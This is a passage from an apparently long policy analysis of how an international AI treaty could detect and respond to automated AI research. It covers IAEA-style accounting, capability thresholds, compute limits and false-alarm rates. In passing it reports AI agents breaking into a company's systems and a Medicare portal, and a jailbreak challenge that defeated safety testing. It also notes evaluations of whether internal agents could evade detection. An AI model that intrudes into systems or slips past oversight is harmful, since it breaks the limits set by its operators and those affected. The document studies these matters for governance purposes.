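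For example, states could write a module on stolen weights now. It might require the developer to give other governments the information they need to recognise the model, and require cloud companies to check within two days whether any customer was running a copy. Ministers could leave the module unsigned until a theft happened, or agree that a confirmed theft would put it into effect automatically. The second version is much closer to the older treaty triggers, but ministers would have to commit before they knew which country's company would be embarrassed.

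Wilkinson and colleagues think that other steps could come before a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. National AI safety institutes could receive formal emergency powers instead of only giving advice. Both steps would leave some experienced people in place when a larger agreement became possible.

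The historical evidence for relying on crises to produce international rules is mixed. Chernobyl led quickly to the nuclear accident convention, and the 2008 financial crisis led to new international banking rules. COVID-19 was at least as serious, but Wilkinson and colleagues think it produced few lasting international rules or institutions. They attribute the difference partly to whether the harm falls on all the major powers alike and whether people agree about what happened. People mostly agree about what happened in the break-ins of 2026, but the harm was not shared among the major powers, since the break-ins hit one company and one Australian portal. A handful of cases can't show that these two conditions are decisive, and Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the use of any prepared text will still depend on political will.

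Political will may be scarce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. VOA quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Prepared agreements take little effort to write, though, and a module that only required information sharing would commit either government to much less than a halt to research would.

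Heavy consequences discourage honest reporting, so drafters could separate those consequences from the notice, as the health regulations do. A notice would start information sharing and an investigation, and anything heavier would wait for a determination by someone other than the developer.

### What a quiet year would mean

An incident is good evidence of capability, because an agent that has broken into a company's systems can evidently do so. However, a laboratory without incidents may still have capable systems. It may go a year without an incident because its AI systems do little research, because they do a great deal under good safeguards, or because nobody noticed what went wrong.

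Take two invented laboratories. At the first, AI does 10% of the research. Its agents carry out a million tasks a year, and its safeguards are poor, so that one task in 500,000 causes a serious incident. At the second, AI does 90% of the research. Its agents carry out 20 million tasks, but only one in 40 million causes a serious incident. The expected numbers of incidents in a year are

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000} = 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{20{,}000{,}000}{40{,}000{,}000} = 0.5$$

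If incidents happen independently, the chance of a year without any is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, at the first laboratory and $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, at the second. An outsider who saw an incident at only one laboratory would probably guess that the other had automated less. In this example that guess would usually be wrong, and better safeguards at the second laboratory would make it wrong more often.

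Even a real incident may be weak evidence of a model's research ability. Breaking into a portal and designing a useful experiment require overlapping skills, but a model could be good at one and mediocre at the other.

The record of incidents is also incomplete at any given time. A government that checked a list of known AI break-ins on 31 July 2026 would have found Hugging Face but not the Medicare portal, even though OpenAI's agents had been inside the portal six weeks earlier.

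## Parts of trigger design that must be rebuilt

A laboratory can automate most of its research without causing an incident, so a treaty about automation has to require regular measurements of it. The nearest precedent is nuclear safeguards, which are separate from the accident convention. States keep accounts of their civilian uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors check those accounts on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

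### Accounting for plutonium

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material a state might need to build one nuclear explosive. It also estimates a conversion time, which is how long the state would take to turn that material into metal bomb parts if it already had the factories and had tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
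|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in pure compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes guidance that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in approximately the conversion time. For decades the IAEA's timeliness goals were one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Converting plutonium metal would take less than a month, so the goals were already a compromise. The agency now plans its inspections state by state, and may accept longer detection times where it has found no sign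 of undeclared material.

Safeguards also cover gradual change. A state could take 8 kg of plutonium in one night, or it could take 22 grams a day for a year. To catch the slow version, the plant's operator periodically takes stock and calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore compare it with its expected standard deviation, $\sigma$, and typically treat it as significant only if it is more than two or three $\sigma$ from zero.

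This alarm can miss the removal of several kilograms of plutonium. At plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, the agency expects $\sigma$ to be about 1% of the plutonium in the balance. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg between stocktakes, so that $\sigma$ is 8 kg and the alarm limit is 16 kg. If somebody removes 8 kg, the alarm goes off only if measurement error adds at least another 8 kg, which has about a 16% chance of happening. Inspectors therefore use other tools as well, including seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

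Inspectors can account for plutonium because whatever enters a plant must either still be there or have left, apart from what reactors create and radioactive decay removes, both of which engineers can calculate. Research cannot be tracked this way, because an AI agent that designs an experiment uses up nothing an inspector can weigh, and a company can copy the resulting idea to another site without the first site losing it. Inspectors therefore cannot use a laboratory's records to work out that, for example, 5% of its research is missing.

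The conversion times are also stable. Spent fuel takes about as long to process this year as last year, whereas an AI laboratory may make its next advance much faster than its last. An AI treaty could still borrow the schedule of readings, the practice of basing deadlines on how fast the danger develops, and alarm limits that allow for measurement error.

### Readings in place of an event

Each developer could report the same indicators every quarter, chosen from the metrics of Chan and colleagues. Several indicators are better than one because they go wrong for different reasons. For example, a rise in the price of computing inflates the capital share but doesn't change the share of research that AI leads.

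The simplest rule triggers duties when an indicator passes a fixed level. A rule could instead trigger them when the indicator rises quickly. The share of Anthropic's research that its AI led rose by at least 25 percentage points between February and August 2026, so it must have risen by at least 12.5 points in at least one of those two quarters. A rule that triggered at a rise of ten points in a quarter would therefore have taken effect by August, when the share was still far below 50%.

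A company can easily evade a speed rule by moving slowly. If its share rises by nine points every quarter, it can go from 10% to 91% in nine quarters without triggering the rule. This resembles taking 22 grams of plutonium a day, and the remedy is similar. Drafters should add a limit on the total rise over a longer period, such as 20 points in a year.

Tolerance-based monitoring compares each reading with a forecast. Before each quarter, a technical panel would predict how fast a laboratory's models should improve, given its past record and its declared chips and staff, and would state the likely error of that prediction. Improvement that the declared inputs could not explain would be roughly equivalent to material unaccounted for, and would trigger an inquiry if it were too large to be a forecasting error.

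This rule is easier to check than a fixed threshold. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the company had reached a twofold speed-up, but it did rule out an unchanged pace. Even that finding isn't entirely secure, since one of the alternative analyses found only a slight acceleration.

An unexplained improvement shows that the forecast was wrong, but it doesn't establish danger, because the company's human researchers may have had a good idea. Forecasters could also get used to the acceleration they are supposed to detect. Suppose that progress gets 10% faster every quarter, that the tolerance is 20%, and that the panel takes each quarter's pace as the baseline for the next. No reading falls outside the tolerance, but after two years progress is $1.1^8$, or about 2.1, times as fast. To prevent this, the treaty would have to fix the baseline at a stated date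 and let the panel change it only for stated reasons.

### Working back from the danger line

With scheduled readings, a treaty loses time in three places. A laboratory may cross the line just after one reading, and nobody will notice until the next one, $m$ months later. Verifying the result takes $v$ months, and putting safeguards in place takes another $r$. The indicator keeps rising throughout. If it doubles every $d$ months, it will have grown by a factor of $2^{(m+v+r)/d}$ by the time the safeguards are ready. To keep it from passing the danger line $D$ before then, duties must start at an action line $A$, where

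$$A \times 2^{(m+v+r)/d} = D, \quad \text{so} \quad A = \frac{D}{2^{(m+v+r)/d}}$$

An example trigger could use the time horizon as its indicator and set the danger line at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. This number is invented, and nobody has shown that danger begins there. With quarterly readings, one month to verify and four months to respond, the total delay is eight months. If time horizons double every four months, they double twice during the delay, so the action line is a quarter of the danger line, or 40 hours. With the doubling time of 89 days that METR estimated in January 2026, the action line falls to about 24 hours.

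| Readings | Verify | Respond | Action line if $d$ is 4 months | Action line if $d$ is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 12 months | 1 month | 4 months | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| Every 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 40 hours | 24 hours |
| Every month | 1 month | 4 months | 57 hours | 39 hours |
| Every month | 1 month | 1 month | 95 hours | 79 hours |

If treaty members measured AI capabilities only once a year, they would have to set the action line at a level that AI systems have already passed. The treaty's duties would then apply from the day it came into force, and it would hardly need a trigger. If developers built the safeguards in advance and could switch them on within a month, the action line could be more than twice as high as with quarterly readings and a four-month response.

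Both 24 and 40 hours are above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol was below both lines on the strictest of METR's three scorings and above both on the other two. Drafters can allow for errors by lowering the line further. If a reading might be only half the true value, the 40-hour line should become 20, which is still above the reliable range.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, which an intelligence explosion would shorten. Suppose the doubling time is four months for the first half of the eight-month delay and two months for the second half. The time horizon then doubles three times, so a laboratory that crossed the action line at 40 hours would have reached 320 hours, twice the danger line, by the time the safeguards were ready. Cautious drafters would use the shortest doubling time that the treaty's experts considered plausible, and would shorten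 the interval between readings if the doubling sped up.

### Evaluators who stay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators could measure AI capabilities themselves, or at least watch the company do so.

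Little that has happened so far clearly results from these pledges. METR's study inside Anthropic started in August, before Amodei made his pledge. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* offers other developers similar studies of whether training hides evidence of worse misbehaviour, whether a company's internal AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation speeds up the growth of capabilities. In late November 2026, METR listed two past exercises of this kind, both begun before the pledges, and no evaluation of an OpenAI model since June. OpenAI may have let in other evaluators without announcing it.

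The company is probably the best unit to assess. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to periodically assess each developer as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. A treaty body would find this more useful than a report on one model, because a company's unreleased models may be much more capable than anything it sells.

Evaluators currently depend on developers' permission. METR takes no payment from developers for this work, but it needs access to their models and staff. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had just run an assessment of AI companies, objects that outside evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. An evaluator who expects to need access again next year may also hesitate to write something embarrassing, even if nobody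 threatens to withdraw that access.

A treaty could turn the permission into a right. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) allowed American and Soviet inspectors to stay around the clock at certain sites in the other country, where they checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a missile or other item limited by the treaty (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). Its successor, New START, replaced this with periodic inspections and exchanges of data, perhaps because permanent monitoring is expensive. The difference matters more for AI, because a missile factory can't change much between twice-yearly inspections, while an AI laboratory may have replaced its best model.

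National governments could begin measuring without a treaty. METR's *AI Action Plan comment*, a submission on American AI policy, asks the US government to measure how far the leading American developers have automated their research. Unlike METR, a government can order a company to cooperate. But other governments might not believe the American figures, so the measurements would help a treaty only if foreign experts could take part in them or repeat them.

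### Who decides that a laboratory has crossed the line

Someone then has to judge the reading. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, it acted as observer, notifier and decider. Nuclear safeguards separate these roles. IAEA inspectors collect the evidence, and the agency's 35-state board decides whether to refer a state to the UN Security Council. Thirteen of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology.

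This separation protects the inspectors from some political pressure, but it leaves the response to the great powers. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the agency cannot punish anyone itself. After an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, the board referred Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons found Syria in violation in 2021 and suspended some of its privileges, but stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and has a veto.

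The commission that handled disputes under START I decided by consensus, so either government could block a finding against itself. This problem would be worse in AI, because the states with vetoes also have the leading laboratories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The draft favors a small group of decision-makers because it can act quickly, but it can do so only when its members agree.

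Drafters could limit the damage by giving states less to decide. Embedded evaluators would certify each reading, using a scoring method that the parties had fixed beforehand. If the reading was above the action line, light duties such as more frequent reports would follow automatically. A panel of experts would then have one month to rule on whether the laboratory had crossed the line, and if it missed the deadline, the crossing would stand. Governments would vote only on the heaviest measures. A party could still obstruct the treaty, but it would have to dispute a certified reading. Disputes would shift to the choice of scoring method, however, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how much can depend on that choice.

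### When a reading is missing

A company may try to avoid a measurement that would put it over the threshold. It could delete records, reorganise its staff so that this year's survey can't be compared with last year's, or refuse to give evaluators its newest model. If missing data had no consequence, companies above the threshold would have a strong incentive not to provide it. A treaty could remove that incentive by treating missing data as evidence that the threshold has been crossed.

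Such a rule can punish honest laboratories that are unable to produce the required readings, so its fairness depends on how often that happens. Suppose ten laboratories are party to the scheme. Two are above the threshold and stay silent, and the other eight want to comply. If the readings are so hard to produce that a quarter of the honest laboratories fail, the rule catches two innocent laboratories along with the two guilty ones. If only one honest laboratory in 20 fails, it catches an average of 0.4 innocent laboratories. The rule therefore works for simple records, such as how much computing power a laboratory's own agents used, but works badly for measurements that nobody yet knows how to make.

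Researchers also disagree about what companies should have to prove, and Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests whose results would convince the public, such as a controlled trial of whether a model enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety.

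The second position is attractive because developers have most of the evidence, but current science may not let them supply the proof it requires. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. According to Righetti, a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill probably lacks the skill, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A treaty that requires proof nobody can supply is in effect a ban, and its drafters should defend it as one.

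The IAEA's annual conclusions suggest a middle course. For 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). For 61 others that had also accepted extended inspections, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states that had not accepted extended inspections, and drew no conclusion for three states with no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

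When the evidence was incomplete, these states received a weaker assurance, which other governments could take into account, but none had to stop its nuclear programme. An AI body could report that a laboratory was below the capability threshold, that it was below the threshold on the evidence it had disclosed, or that nobody could tell. A missing result would first lead to an inspection. It would count as crossing the threshold only if the laboratory blocked the inspection or failed to keep records it could have kept.

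### What a limit on computing power still measures

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is much easier to check than automation, because large amounts of it require expensive chips and most of those chips come from a few suppliers. But the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulation at anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

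The two draft treaties use compute thresholds for different purposes. In the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the threshold only has to identify the models worth auditing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require approval and monitoring for training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP and prohibit anything above $10^{24}$. To support these limits, it would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

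A mistake in the upper line therefore does more harm under the draft agreement than under the conditional treaty. If the line is too low, the agreement prohibits harmless models, whereas the conditional treaty would waste some auditors' time. The draft agreement would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek's R1, which used about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

Better algorithms steadily weaken both lines, because they let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. As cited earlier, Epoch estimates that the compute needed halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months. A developer would need to be four times as efficient to build a model like R1 with $10^{24}$ FLOP. That takes two halvings, so such a model would become legal after 9 to 29 months even if nobody changed the limit.

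To hold capability steady, the treaty body would have to lower its limit about as fast as algorithms improved. Miotti and Wasil suggest a review at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. Each reduction would make some existing projects illegal and give their owners a reason to oppose it. The draft agreement would restrict research on algorithms to slow their progress, but inspectors would find those restrictions much harder to verify than a limit on chips.

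The link between training compute and research automation is weak even if algorithms don't improve. Suppose a company trains one model in January and uses it for 10% of its research. By December it has connected the same model to its code and experiments, runs a hundred times as many copies, and uses it for 90%. Its training compute hasn't changed. A limit on training compute restricts how good the AI researchers can become, but not how many copies of them a company runs.

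Other proxies are more closely tied to the use of AI in research. Bodkin and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal by Lifland and others that would cap the computing power used for capabilities research and make developers wait a set time before using a new model in AI research. The waiting period is more practical as a trigger because it starts on the date training ends, so nobody has to estimate a percentage. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody inside the company was using the model early.

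### Ending the duties

WHO can end a health emergency once the outbreak subsides, but research automation probably won't decline, because no company will want to go back to writing all its code by hand. Duties that lasted until automation fell back below the threshold might therefore never end. The rule for ending them has to depend on something else, such as better safeguards.

Finke graded several conditions for relaxing a limit on AI by his two tests, accuracy and verifiability.

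| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High |
| Enough progress in safety research and social preparedness | High | Medium |

The grade for incidents seems too high because, as Finke acknowledges, a period without incidents proves little. He adds that someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

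A test that Finke describes shows why progress in safety is hard to verify. Developers of one AI system gave paid testers about 3,000 hours in total to make it produce harmful material in ten different cases, and no tester succeeded in all ten. In an open challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Under a treaty that relaxed its limits once no tester could succeed in every case, the system would have qualified and then failed within a week.

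Finke would postpone the decision. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so the other members would have time to respond if a state outside the agreement began to catch up.

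This is sensible for a limit that starts immediately, but it has two weaknesses. First, a party that expects to gain from a return to unlimited development can reject every condition and wait for the agreement to end. Drafters could address this by making the current limits continue until the parties agree on new ones, though states might then be less willing to join. Second, because algorithms improve, a compute limit that stays the same for five years becomes looser in effect every month. Fixing this requires a schedule for lowering the limit, under which any party that wants to keep it unchanged would have to justify doing so.

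### How much automation is too much

Even after all these repairs, someone must still choose the danger line. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody knows which value of the proposed metrics would indicate excessive risk. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but considers its effects on the pace of progress and on risk less well understood. Some researchers doubt that a good line is possible. One whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that the more concrete a red line became, the less it had to do with the intelligence explosion that people feared.

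The significant quantity is somewhat arbitrary too. Critics have long argued that 8 kg of plutonium is too high a threshold, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. But physics limits that dispute to a fairly narrow range. In AI, two well-informed negotiators could easily disagree by a factor of ten, with one wanting to draw the danger line at a time horizon of 50 hours and the other at 500.

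Fast growth makes this disagreement less serious. A tenfold gap in time horizon is about 3.3 doublings, which take about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and less than ten months if it doubles every 89 days. So the negotiators differ by about a year over when the duties should start. If safeguards take years to develop, both sides should agree that work on them must begin now. Fast growth doesn't help if returns to automated research fade, so that there is no danger line, because the duties would then be a burden indefinitely with no benefit.

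A trigger could also measure something with a clearer minimum. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors embedded in a laboratory pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who may not use AI during the interview. The researchers must show that they thoroughly understand how the research was designed and carried out, and that they know its results well. They don't have to explain the model's inner workings better than anyone else in the field could. If they fail, that work stops until they correct the problem, and repeated failures can suspend a whole unit's right to release models.

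A failed comprehension audit has a date, a place and a named team, so it would give a treaty the discrete event that automation lacks. Audits would also catch managers who approve every AI proposal without reading it. But passing an audit depends on the auditors' judgement, and a company whose staff understood their work could pass every audit while its research accelerated dangerously. Comprehension audits could reasonably trigger limits on poorly supervised research, but a treaty would still need to measure how fast research is advancing.

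False alarms are a further cost, and scheduled readings produce them by design. Suppose a treaty body tests six indicators at each of five laboratories every quarter, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, which is the rate that the IAEA gives as an example for missing nuclear material. That makes 120 tests a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

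$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 70\%$$

If an alarm requires two of a laboratory's six indicators to be out of range in the same quarter, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3%. The real figure would be higher, because one change in record-keeping can shift several indicators together. The stricter rule would also miss some genuine accelerations that appear first in a single indicator.

How many false alarms states should accept depends on what an alarm triggers. Suppose an unnecessary halt costs $5 billion and a timely one prevents $100 billion of damage, the upper figure in Karnofsky's criteria. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 5%. If the alarm only sends inspectors to check the reading, at a cost of perhaps $5 million, a chance of one in 20,000 would be enough, provided the inspection led to a halt when one was needed. A treaty can therefore require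 an inspection when one indicator looks odd, and a halt only after inspectors confirm the reading.

Some false alarms may also be deliberate. A government whose companies are behind has an interest in finding that the leading laboratory has crossed the threshold, since a halt would let its own companies catch up. The treaty could remove most of that advantage by making every laboratory near the frontier stop at the same time, but then each false alarm would halt several laboratories instead of one.
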